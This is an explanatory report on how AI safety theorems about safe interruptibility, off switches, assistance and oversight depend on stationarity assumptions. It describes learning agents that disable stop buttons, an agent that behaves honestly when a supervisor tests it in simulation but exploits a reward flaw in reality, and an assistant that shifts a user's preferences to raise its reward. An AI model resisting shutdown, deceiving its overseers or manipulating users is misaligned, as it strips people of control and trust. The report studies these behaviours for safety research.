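# Stationarity assumptions in safe interruptibility, assistance games and oversight theorems

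## What can be stationary: the world, the reward, other people, and the law of change

Something is stationary if it doesn't change with time. In the theory of sequential decision-making, the word usually describes an agent's environment, and means that the same action in the same situation always has the same probability of each outcome. Much of the mathematics of AI safety rests on an assumption of this kind, including theorems about agents that a person can interrupt without teaching them to avoid interruption, machines that have reason to let a person switch them off, assistants that learn what a person wants, and people who supervise AI systems. But people change their minds and respond to the machines around them, and the machines sometimes change them. Whether a theorem still holds when this happens depends on what its proof assumes is fixed, and "the environment is stationary" can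 mean at least four things.

### The decision process

Most of these results use a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of states, actions, a transition kernel, a reward and a discount. The transition kernel P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The reward r(s, a, s′) is the number the agent receives for that step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, weights a reward k steps ahead by γ^k.

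Suppose a robot works in two rooms joined by a corridor. The state is the room it is in. Each day it either carries a parcel across, for a reward of 1, or stays and sweeps, for a reward of 0.7. Crossing puts the robot in the other room and sweeping leaves it in the same one, so the transition kernel is trivial.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Two equations tie them together:

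Q^π(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ]

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

With γ = 0.9, crossing every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Sweeping today and crossing every day after that is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7, so the robot should cross.

None of these quantities has a time subscript. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) proves that none is needed while the kernel, reward and discount stay the same, because the optimal values are then equal at every time step and some unchanging policy is optimal. Once the kernel or the reward depends on time, every symbol needs a subscript. The policy becomes a sequence π₀, π₁, π₂, …, the best action in a given state can differ between time steps, and the Q-value at time t depends on the next step's values, V_{t+1}, which may be very different from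 V_t.

An agent that does not know the kernel has to learn from experience. Q-learning, one of the best-studied methods, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and after each step revises the entry for the action it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. The rule combines many noisy samples into one entry, which makes sense if they all come from the same source. The usual convergence proof also requires that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often, and that the step sizes for each state-action pair have an infinite sum (so the estimate can move as far as it needs to) but a finite sum of squares (so the effect of the noise shrinks to zero).

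### Four things a proof can keep fixed

A transition kernel is stationary if P_t(s′ | s, a) is the same for every t. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) gives a glider in shifting air and a vehicle in changing traffic as cases where it is not. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a stationary kernel from a stationary process, which in probability theory is one whose distributions all stay the same when it is shifted in time. A process can therefore be non-stationary even when its kernel is fixed. For example, a robot that is still learning may sweep a lot in its first month and hardly at all in its second, so its data change even though the building does not.

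**The reward.** The tenants can stop wanting parcels even if the corridor stays the same. Unlike the scoring rules of a game, what people want changes all the time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this observation. Wibowo and colleagues treat rewards and transitions as separate sources of change, alongside the starting state, what the agent observes, and how its chosen actions are carried out. They warn that good performance under one kind of shift does not establish good performance under another. Similarly, a guarantee that holds when the reward drifts may still require a fixed transition kernel.

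**The behaviour of other parties.** Other agents, human or artificial, are part of what any one agent faces. Suppose a second robot shares the corridor and picks action b with probability π₂(b | s). The kernel that the first robot experiences is then an average over what the second one does:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the first robot has an ordinary stationary problem if π₂ never changes. If the second robot is also learning, π₂ changes, and so does the left-hand side, even though the joint kernel P(s′ | s, a, b) on the right stays fixed. The reward is averaged over the second robot's actions in the same way. A person who can press a stop button plays the same role as the second robot, and so does an overseer who grades an AI's answers.

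**The law of change.** Something may change while the rule governing the change stays fixed. The 2020 review gives the example of a taxi driver who faces different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening, in a pattern that repeats daily. In other models, a hidden variable switches between a few regimes with constant probabilities.

A weaker version fixes only a limit on the change. A Lipschitz condition limits its speed, so that for some constant C, the kernel or reward at times t and t′ differs by at most C times |t − t′|. A variation budget limits the total change over the whole run. One of these is needed because, according to the review, an arbitrarily changing environment gives no consistent signal to learn from. Every guarantee for a changing world therefore still assumes that something is fixed, even if it is only a limit on the change.

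Two equally fixed laws of change can affect a learner very differently. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt through their record of past interaction while their parameters stay frozen, distinguishes regimes that recur from one-way change such as gradual degradation. Old evidence becomes reliable again when an old regime returns, but after one-way change it may never do so, and an agent will be wrong for as long as it relies on that evidence.

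### Four neighbours of stationarity

Proofs often assume several other things along with a fixed kernel, so it is easy to attribute a result to stationarity when the result depends on one of those other assumptions.

The Markov property requires that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. A kernel can satisfy it on each day and still change from one day to the next. The property can also fail when the underlying rule never changes. For example, if a lock always jams after its tenth use but the state records only which room the robot is in, the state omits the number of past uses, which determines whether the lock will work.

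Without full observability, the parts of the state that an agent cannot see may look to it like drift. According to *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, any MDP whose kernel and reward change with time is equivalent to a partially observable MDP with a fixed kernel, in which time is the hidden part of the state. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another example. When actions take effect late, an agent that ignores its own pending actions faces an environment that seems to shift, although its own recent actions cause the shift.

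Episodic resets return the agent to a starting point, but the rules may still change between episodes. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023), every episode begins in the same state, while the transition kernel is indexed by episode and may differ from one to the next. Similarly, a household robot may return to its dock each night, but the household may have changed by morning, for example because a baby has arrived. Episodes can also make behaviour depend on time even when the kernel does not, because an agent with three days left has no reason to start a job that would only produce a reward on the fourth.

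The last neighbour is the assumption that the agent can always get back. An MDP is communicating if every state can be reached from every other in finite time. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, name this along with ergodicity, episodic tasks and recoverability as premises that let an agent explore everything infinitely often, without which the usual talk of convergence to optimal values makes little sense. A fixed kernel does not supply it. Put an open stairwell in the corridor, and the probability of falling in can be the same every day for a thousand years; the robot still learns about the stairwell once. (Orseau and Armstrong also treat agents in any computable environment, where mistakes can be permanent.)

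### Putting the change into the state

A standard and correct reply to all worries about non-stationarity is that it comes from leaving something out of the state, and that adding the missing part, which is called state augmentation, removes it. How much harder this makes learning depends entirely on what is added.

Suppose a shutter closes the corridor on even-numbered days, and a robot that tries to cross then stays where it is and earns nothing. If the state is only the room, the kernel depends on the date, because an attempt to cross succeeds with probability 1 on odd days and 0 on even ones. Adding the day's parity to the state gives four states, (room A, odd), (room A, even), (room B, odd) and (room B, even), with a fixed kernel. The robot can also return to any of them in four days. From (A, odd) it crosses to (B, even), sweeps for a day to get to (B, odd), crosses to (A, even), and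 sweeps for another day to get back to (A, odd).

If a robot sees only the room and tries the corridor equally often on odd and even days, the reward for crossing appears random and averages 0.5. Sweeping yields 0.7, so in the long run this robot does best by sweeping every day. A robot that also sees the day's parity does better, averaging 0.85 by crossing on odd days and sweeping on even ones.

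Parity works because someone knew the pattern. If nobody does, one can still add the day number to the state, making it (room, day number). This turns any time-dependent kernel into a fixed one, but it breaks other premises. The robot is now in (room A, day 17) at most once, so it picks one action there and never learns what the other would have brought. As Lecarpentier and Rachelson put it, "no exploration is allowed along the temporal axis". Q-learning requires the step sizes for each state and action to add up to infinity, which is impossible when there is at most one step and its size is at most 1. The process is also no longer communicating, because nothing leads from day 18 back to day 17. Over an unlimited run, the set of states is infinite, while the standard proof requires a finite one.

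In Chen and Allen's setting, each pair of time and state occurs at most once per episode, but an agent can still visit it repeatedly by replaying the same schedule over many episodes. They tested this in a small grid world whose rules change with time. Ordinary Q-learning failed to find the optimal policy. Their time-indexed versions succeeded, but needed a table that grows in proportion to the length of the episode. Such replays are possible in a simulator, but not in a person's life or in the spread of a technology through a society, so adding time to the state helps little in the cases that matter most for safety.

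Whether adding a variable to the state is useful depends on whether the variable takes a manageable number of values, whether the agent can observe it, and whether each value recurs. Parity meets all three conditions, but a date never recurs. A person's preferences may or may not meet them, and adding those preferences to the state would still not determine whether the earlier or later ones should count.

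### Change from outside and change the agent causes

Exogenous change happens whatever the AI does, while endogenous change is caused or sped up by the AI's own actions. In the reinforcement-learning literature, these are mostly called "passive" and "active" change. The shutter in the corridor is an example of exogenous change. If the robot's wheels wore down the floor until it became impassable, that change would be endogenous.

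A story from Carroll and colleagues contains both an exogenous and an endogenous change in what a person wants. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. This change in what she wants is exogenous because her illness caused it, not the assistant. But the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her worries, and Alice ends up eating badly and content to do so. This second change is endogenous because the assistant caused it.

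*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) gives the distinction a formal test. Write J_i(π) for how well a policy π would perform in episode i. If change is purely exogenous, then for any two policies β₁ and β₂ that the agent might actually have been running,

E_β₁[ J_{i+1}(π) | J_i(π) ] = E_β₂[ J_{i+1}(π) | J_i(π) ].

The equality means that π's expected performance tomorrow, given its performance today, does not depend on what the agent does in the meantime. Under endogenous change the equality can fail. Records gathered under one policy then misrepresent what another policy would have encountered, because the other policy would have changed the world differently. According to the same work, this problem disappears when the forecast is about the policy that produced the records. A company could therefore predict Alice's contentment under her current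 assistant quite well without learning that the assistant was the cause, but its predictions would go wrong once it changed the assistant.

For safety, the larger difference is in the agent's incentives. An agent can forecast exogenous change and prepare for it, but it chooses endogenous change through its actions, so an agent that maximises reward will cause such change whenever doing so increases its reward. This can happen even when the law of change is stationary. In Carroll and colleagues' model, Alice's preferences change even though one fixed kernel gives the joint probabilities of the next state and the person's next preferences, given the current ones and the AI's action.

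### What each result keeps fixed

Orseau and Armstrong's theorem about interrupting Q-learning assumes a fixed transition kernel, a fixed reward, and that every state remains reachable. Their theorem for computable environments drops the Markov and reachability assumptions but still assumes that a single unchanging program generates the world. The multi-agent version of safe interruptibility lets the other agents learn, so their behaviour may change, but the rules of their shared game stay fixed. The off-switch game fixes both what the human wants and how the human responds to a proposal. In the basic assistance game, the human and AI share a reward that only the human knows. That reward is set at the start, and the transition kernel is stationary. Carroll and colleagues let preferences change but fix the law governing that change. Oversight guarantees typically assume that the overseer's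 way of judging is given. Guarantees for changing worlds usually let both the kernel and the reward change, but fix a limit on how much.

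## Safe interruptibility and where its proof needs a fixed world

The theorem on interrupting Q-learning addresses a problem that Orseau and Armstrong illustrate with a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in, which matters more and has a reward of 1. It rains half the time. When rain catches the robot outside, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it indoors, and it gets no reward for the trip. Because these interruptions cut the reward to 0 on half its trips, a robot that learns from its rewards has more reason to stay in and sort, which nobody meant to teach it. A robot with more options might learn something worse, such as how to disable its off switch.

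Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers specified the reward correctly. An interruption therefore gives the robot no information about the task, and the robot should eventually behave as if nobody had ever interrupted it. They warn that deleting the interrupted periods from its data is not a solution, because the deletion is likely to introduce its own bias.

### An interruption as something the agent does

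"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes interrupting a robot by changing its behaviour rather than its observations. When an interruption starts, a different policy temporarily takes over, and the learning algorithm treats the resulting actions as if the robot had chosen them itself.

An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function I(h), a number between 0 and 1, determines whether an interruption should start after the history h, for example because an operator has sent a signal or a sensor shows the robot at the edge of a cliff. The compliance probability θ_t limits how often the agent gives way at time t. The interruption policy π_INT chooses the actions in the meantime, such as stepping back from the cliff. Together they turn any base policy π into an interruptible one:

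INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

If I(h) = 1 and θ_t = 0.9, the robot obeys the interruption with probability 0.9 and otherwise does what it would have done without it.

θ_t is the probability that the agent complies once somebody has pressed the stop button. It is part of the agent's own program and is separate from how often people press the button. It starts below 1, so the agent sometimes ignores the button, because a robot that always stops at the warehouse door never learns what carrying boxes is worth. θ_t then rises towards 1 slowly enough for the robot to try everything.

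### The definition

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, summarised the aim as an agent that acts "just as though it will never experience any further interruptions". MIRI described this as one part of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let its operators correct or replace it.

To make the aim precise, take the history that the agent has actually lived through, interruptions included, and suppose that the interruptions stop now. Let V_t(π) be the discounted reward that the base policy would collect from time t on, and V_t(π*) what the optimal policy for that environment would collect from the same point. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some schedule of θ_t rising to 1 gives

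V_t(π*) − V_t(π) → 0 with probability 1.

This is the strong form. The weak form requires only that the average of these gaps over time goes to 0, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare.

Both forms concern only the limit, so an agent can behave badly for any finite length of time and still satisfy them. Both also measure the agent against π*, so they require it to do its task optimally in the end, which is much more than leaving the button alone.

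### Why the best interruptible policy fails

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that an agent that maximises its reward while taking future interruptions into account can fail even the weak form of safe interruptibility. The discount in their example is 0.5. In state s₁, action a earns 1 and leads to s₂, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in s₁. In s₂, action a earns 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which earns 0.

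Without interruptions the best plan is to take a every time, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Now suppose that θ is at least 0.5. The same plan earns 1 at the first step and at most 0.5 on average at the second. Even if nothing went wrong after that, it would be worth no more than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.75.

Taking b in s₁ forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in s₁ and is never interrupted again. Even if people promised to stop pressing the button, it would still collect 1.8 where 2 was available. The gap is 0.2 at every time step, so neither it nor its average goes to 0. As θ approaches 1, the bound of 1.75 falls to 1.5, so the more reliably the button works, the more the agent gains by avoiding it.

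### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

Q-learning moves the entry for (s, a) towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). The maximum is over all the actions available in the next state, regardless of which one the agent takes. Suppose the agent takes a in s₁ and arrives in s₂, where an interruption makes it take b. The entry for (s₁, a) still moves towards 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because the best action in s₂ is worth 2. Interruptions affect which entries the agent updates and how often, but not the value that each entry approaches. In s₁, the entries end up at 2 for action a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for action b, so the agent chooses a.

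This is off-policy learning. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Under interruption, a′ comes from π_INT. With θ near 1, Sarsa's entry for (s₁, a) can't settle above about 1.5, while the entry for b settles at 1.8, so Sarsa chooses b and fails in the same way as the agent above.

A small change repairs it. In Safe Sarsa the agent draws a′ afresh from its own base policy when it updates the table, even if the interruption has just imposed a different action. The table then converges to the same values as Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that both Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense, under conditions that they state for Markov decision processes. (Their result for computable environments is of the weak kind.)

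An easier way to get a safely interruptible agent is to train it without interruptions until it has found the optimal policy, then add the button. Orseau and Armstrong mention this, and reply that the real issue is an agent "constantly learning and adapting to a changing environment". That is a good reason to study interruptions during learning, but their proof for Q-learning does not cover changing environments.

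### The premises, one by one

The proof follows the difference between the current table and the optimal one, Δ_t = Q_t − Q*, and shows that it shrinks to 0. It relies on a convergence lemma from the 1990s. For each update, the expected error of the new sample must be at most

γ × (the largest current error) + c_t,

where c_t is a leftover term that has to vanish as t grows. Since γ is below 1, errors shrink on average with each round of updates, and nothing remains once c_t has gone.

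Q* doesn't depend on time because the kernel P and reward r are fixed. If the kernel at time t differs from the one that defines Q*, its samples give slightly wrong target values, and the error becomes part of c_t. If the environment keeps drifting, c_t never vanishes and the proof fails at that step.

Some change is therefore harmless. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) proves that Q-learning converges in a non-stationary environment if the deviation from a limiting kernel shrinks to zero. *Searching for Plannable Domains can Speed up Reinforcement Learning* bounds the error when small changes persist. If the kernel always stays within δ of a fixed one, the errors in the table eventually stay below 2γMδ / (1 − γ), where M is the gap between the largest and smallest optimal Q-values. In the two-state example, γ is 0.5 and M is 1, so the bound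 is 2δ. The entries for a and b in s₁ differ by 0.1, so the agent still prefers a if δ is below 0.025.

Neither result addresses interruptions, but both should still hold for an interrupted agent, because interruptions change only which actions the agent tries, and it still tries all of them infinitely often. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) lets the agent's behaviour vary over time while it learns, but still assumes a fixed kernel and reward.

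**Finitely many states, all reachable.** The lemma requires a finite table and bounded rewards, and the agent must be able to return to every state to keep exploring. Even if every state is reachable at the start, a change in the world can make some of them unreachable, for instance when a door closes for good.

The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum, so the steps shrink towards 0. This does no harm in a fixed world, where a new sample is no better than an old one. But if the world drifts, the newest sample is the best evidence the agent has, and the shrinking steps give it less and less weight.

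**Infinite exploration.** The agent's exploration rate ε must keep falling so that it ends up acting on what it has learned, and its probability θ of obeying an interruption must rise to 1. Yet it must still try every action in every state infinitely often. In a state where an interruption is always due, the agent tries an action that neither the table nor the interruption policy favours only if it disregards the interruption, with probability 1 − θ, then explores, with probability ε, and then picks that action out of m.

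Orseau and Armstrong give two pairs of schedules that are slow enough. In the first, ε and 1 − θ both fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n counts visits to the state. The chance of the coincidence is then proportional to 1/n, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so does the number of tries. But it grows very slowly. With two actions and both constants set to 1, the expected number of tries in the first million visits is about seven. In the second pair, ε and 1 − θ fall like 1/log t, where t is the time step. If both fell like 1/n, the expected number of tries would be finite and the proof would fail. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether compliance can rise faster than in these schedules without losing the guarantee.

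### What drift does

An example invented for this report shows the problem with relying on these premises in a changing world. A robot has a single state and two actions, crossing a corridor and sweeping. It ignores the future, so each entry in its table estimates only the immediate reward. With a step size of 1/n at the nth try of an action, that estimate is the plain average of the action's rewards so far. The corridor has been blocked on all 1,000 of the robot's attempts to cross, so the entry for crossing is 0. Then the corridor opens permanently, and each crossing gives a reward of 1.

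After k more tries the estimate is k / (1,000 + k), which reaches 0.5 when k is 1,000. If the reward for sweeping is 0.7, the robot needs 2,334 more tries before crossing has the higher value in its table.

How long that takes depends on the interruptions. Suppose that an interruption is always due, that the interruption policy is to sweep, and that ε and 1 − θ are both 1/log t (the natural logarithm). At t = 1,000,000 each is about 0.072. The chance of trying the corridor at a given step is then 0.072 × 0.072 × 0.5, or about one in 380, and 1,000 tries take about 380,000 steps from exploration alone. Without any interruptions they would take about 28,000. With an interruption due half the time they would take about 52,000. (A robot on this schedule from the start would have tried the corridor about 3,100 times by then, so an unlucky record of 1,000 tries is a lenient assumption.)

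A robot that is never interrupted also lags behind a drifting world, so drift breaks the optimality that the definition requires even without interruptions. Interruptions make the lag uneven, because the robot makes the fewest updates to the entries for places where people often stop it. This unevenness disappears in the limit in a fixed world but can last in a drifting one.

The resulting bias can go either way. If conditions improve in the places where people interrupt the robot, its estimates there stay too low and it keeps away, like the warehouse robot that stayed indoors. If conditions get worse there, its estimates stay too high and it keeps coming back. The robot doesn't treat interruption as a penalty in either case, because θ does not appear in Q-learning's target value, however the world changes. But someone watching the robot keep away could easily conclude that it had learned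 to avoid the button.

With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate passes 0.5 after seven successful crossings, instead of the 1,000 needed with averaging. But the squared step sizes then have an infinite sum, so in a noisy world the entries never converge and the proof no longer applies. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes a similar tradeoff in a different kind of learner by capping the weight of old data, which slows convergence somewhat but makes the learner more adaptable. Methods designed for drift have a different kind of guarantee.

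Exploration is harder to repair because it conflicts with the safety requirement. To keep up with a changing corridor where people always stop it, the robot would have to keep ignoring the button at some steady rate, but the definition requires that rate to fall to 0. The interruption policy could do the exploring instead, by occasionally sending the robot through the corridor under the operator's control. Q-learning can use that experience as well as any other because it learns off-policy. This only works where the operator considers the corridor safe enough to try, and an operator who did might not have been interrupting the robot there.

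### What an operator may change

The rule for when to interrupt does not have to stay fixed. In their proofs for Markov decision processes, Orseau and Armstrong let the initiation function I depend only on the current state, but they add that most of the results don't need this. If I also depends on the past, it affects the agent's policy but does not change the environment. An operator may therefore press often in the first month and rarely in the second, or start pressing only after three near misses, provided that the robot keeps trying everything. If the operator moves the shelves or decides that boxes outside no longer matter, the task has changed and the theorem no longer applies.

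In practice, which of the two applies depends on how the interruption happens. In the warehouse example, a person picks the robot up and carries it indoors, which changes where the robot's actions lead. In the formal scheme, the robot has to walk in by itself, under π_INT, so its experience still accurately reflects what walking does.

The robot may also be able to see the button's status, say as a red light that is part of its state. The transition kernel then includes how often the light comes on, which changes with the operator's habits. This is harmless if the light affects only whether the robot complies. The optimal values are calculated as if no interruption will follow, so they are the same whether the light is on or off and however often the operator presses the button. If the operator also closes the corridor whenever the light is on, the values differ between the two states, and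 a change in the operator's habits changes the robot's task.

Regular interruptions are also a problem. Under the theorem, a robot that is stopped for an hour every night at two o'clock should still work at one minute to two as if no stop were coming. Orseau and Armstrong would prefer that it plan its work so that the stop does little damage, without resisting the stop. They suspect that this needs a completely different solution.

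### Tests with learning agents

Early experiments in worlds with fixed rules supported the difference between the two kinds of learner. In an example from *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent interrupted during training learns to take a detour to disable the button, then return to its work. The proposed alternative switches the agent's inputs to a simulation when someone presses the button. From the agent's perspective, it keeps earning its usual reward there while the operator moves its body elsewhere.

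*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a standard test for the same problem. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route passes through a cell where, with probability one half, an interruption holds the agent until the episode ends. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption. Two deep learning agents were each trained for a million steps. A2C, which learns on-policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which learns off-policy, ignored the interruptions.

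Rainbow's success depended on learning from the action that was executed rather than the one the agent chose. When an interruption replaced the agent's choice of "left" with "up", which pushed it against a wall, the update had to use "up". If it had used "left", the agent would have learned that going left sometimes leaves it stuck, and so would have treated the interruption as part of the environment. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation to use the executed action. Every episode also started from the same layout under the same rules, so the test gives no evidence about what happens when the environment drifts.

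Leike and colleagues attributed the result to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that this difference does not predict what an agent will do. They keep the transition kernel of a Markov decision process fixed and add a rule P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed when the agent's policy is π and the state is s. The rule can represent a stop button, a broken motor or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the agent act.

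In this setting Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions, provided that it visits every state and action infinitely often. So does Virtual Sarsa, an on-policy method that draws the next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed action, takes future modifications into account, and for some problems it has no stable solution. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those with the highest reward, adapt to modifications in every way that increases reward. In the off-switch grid, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it.

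Langlois and Everitt also built a task in which the supervisor reacts to the agent's whole policy. The agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real, and can do either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. Before any real job, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job, with a penalty of 3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real job, tried to exploit the flaw, and were usually caught. The evolution strategy learned to work honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable, although they received less reward, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

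The indifference that makes Q-learning safe around an off switch makes it fail in another grid from the 2017 suite, where a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes the agent's later actions mostly random. Q-learning drinks the whisky because it plans as though it would still control its actions afterwards. Every algorithm that Langlois and Everitt tested succeeded in one of the off-switch and whisky grids and failed in the other. A designer can sometimes get both right, but only by deciding beforehand which disturbances the agent should treat as part of the world and which it should disregard.

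Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorem also supports the point about operators who change their habits. The values that Q-learning approaches don't depend on P_A, the supervisor's rule for overriding actions, so P_A can vary over time without changing them, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state and action. Empirical Sarsa's values do depend on P_A, so a supervisor who keeps changing the rule also keeps changing the values that algorithm is approaching, even in a fixed world. Langlois and Everitt also warn that an agent that explores at random is not guaranteed to try everything when something else can overrule its choices.

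### Policy gradients and current practice

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters directly to increase the expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether these methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues classed them with Sarsa as unsafe unless modified, and their A2C agent, which uses a policy-gradient method, pressed the button.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) apply the interruption scheme to PPO, a policy-gradient method. They train a simulated drone to fly through traffic while a pilot or a safety system sometimes takes over the steering. During these overrides, the drone's proposed actions have no effect, so the training algorithm leaves those steps out when it adjusts the policy. The critic, a second network that estimates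 future reward, still learns from the whole flight, including the interruptions.

This only partly resembles Safe Sarsa. The critic estimates future reward under both the policy and the interruptions, which is the quantity that biases standard Sarsa. The drone still learns from the steps before an override, and their score includes the override's effect on the flight. If overrides depended on the drone's choices, it could in principle learn to avoid them. In training, the start and length of each override are drawn at random, so the drone has little to gain from trying, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would learn to avoid overrides that did depend on its choices.

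Conrad and colleagues instead studied what happens when the drone gets control back. They found that an override disturbs the memory the drone uses to track traffic, and that it collides more often afterwards. In their best design, a separate input that signalled when the network's actions had been replaced cut these later collisions by 74 per cent. This problem affects policies with memory but does not arise in the Q-learning theorem, because a Q-table is indexed by the current state and has no memory for an interruption to disturb.

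Other work deliberately trains agents to avoid interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots whose true reward is unspecified, with a supervisor's emergency stops as the main evidence of what people want. In their example, a supervisor stops a lander when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Their method also keeps the robot close to an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task.

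The two aims conflict because one assumes the reward is right, so a stop carries no information and the agent should learn nothing from it, while the other assumes the reward is missing, so the agent has to learn mostly from stops. They also differ in what they assume stays fixed. In the theory of Pronovost and colleagues, the probability of a stop depends only on the current state and action. The theory therefore does not cover a supervisor whose standards change, though such a supervisor would not harm an interrupted Q-learner.

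*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility for AI agents as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. It advises developers to place shutdown and override controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. Such controls can enforce every interruption from the first day, without a convergence theorem. But an agent that keeps learning under them still has whatever incentives its training gives it, and enforcing every interruption removes the occasional disobedience through which the Q-learner learned what would have happened without the interruption.

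## Interruptibility when the world follows any computable rule

The theorem about interrupting Q-learning requires finitely many states, a fixed kernel and a way back from every state. Orseau and Armstrong call these assumptions strong, and they prove a second theorem, about an ideal agent, without them. Here an environment is a function that takes the history so far and the agent's latest action and returns the next observation, which includes the reward. The theorem requires only that this function be deterministic, so that the same history and action always lead to the same observation, and computable, so that some program can calculate it.

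### The standard and the agent

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined the two standards that the strong and weak forms of safe interruptibility are based on. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its future reward and the best policy's goes to 0 in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time goes to 0 in every environment of the class.

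AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, because it can stop exploring. It assigns a probability to every computable environment, updates these by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simpler Bayesian agent in a world that may change once. One action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until some unknown day and 1 from then on, and the agent initially gives probability one half to that day never coming. With a discount of 0.9, and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the second action on the first day is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it on day 100 and earns nothing, it becomes 102/103 sure that the day will never come. Another try is then worth at most about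 0.46, so the agent stops trying and won't find out if the change comes later.

Orseau and Armstrong instead adapt an agent from Lattimore and Hutter. The agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and follows the best policy for the first one consistent with its history. At time t it also starts a burst of log t random actions with probability about 1/(2√t). By the millionth step it has started about 1,000 bursts, and a new one lasts about 14 steps.

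The original agent started bursts with probability 1/t. Orseau and Armstrong made them more frequent so that compliance with interruptions could rise faster, as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) instead of 1 − 1/log(log t). At the millionth step, their agent obeys 93 per cent of interruptions instead of 62 per cent.

### How the proof works

A deterministic model makes definite predictions, so one wrong prediction rules it out permanently. The agent therefore only moves down its list, and it never moves past the true program, which makes no wrong predictions. If the true program is number 40, the agent changes its model at most 39 times and then keeps it forever.

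That final model may still be false. Suppose the corridor from the earlier examples is open, but the agent's model represents it as permanently blocked. The agent sweeps every day for a reward of 0.7, and the model predicts the results of sweeping perfectly. As long as the agent acts on this model, it will observe nothing that contradicts the model.

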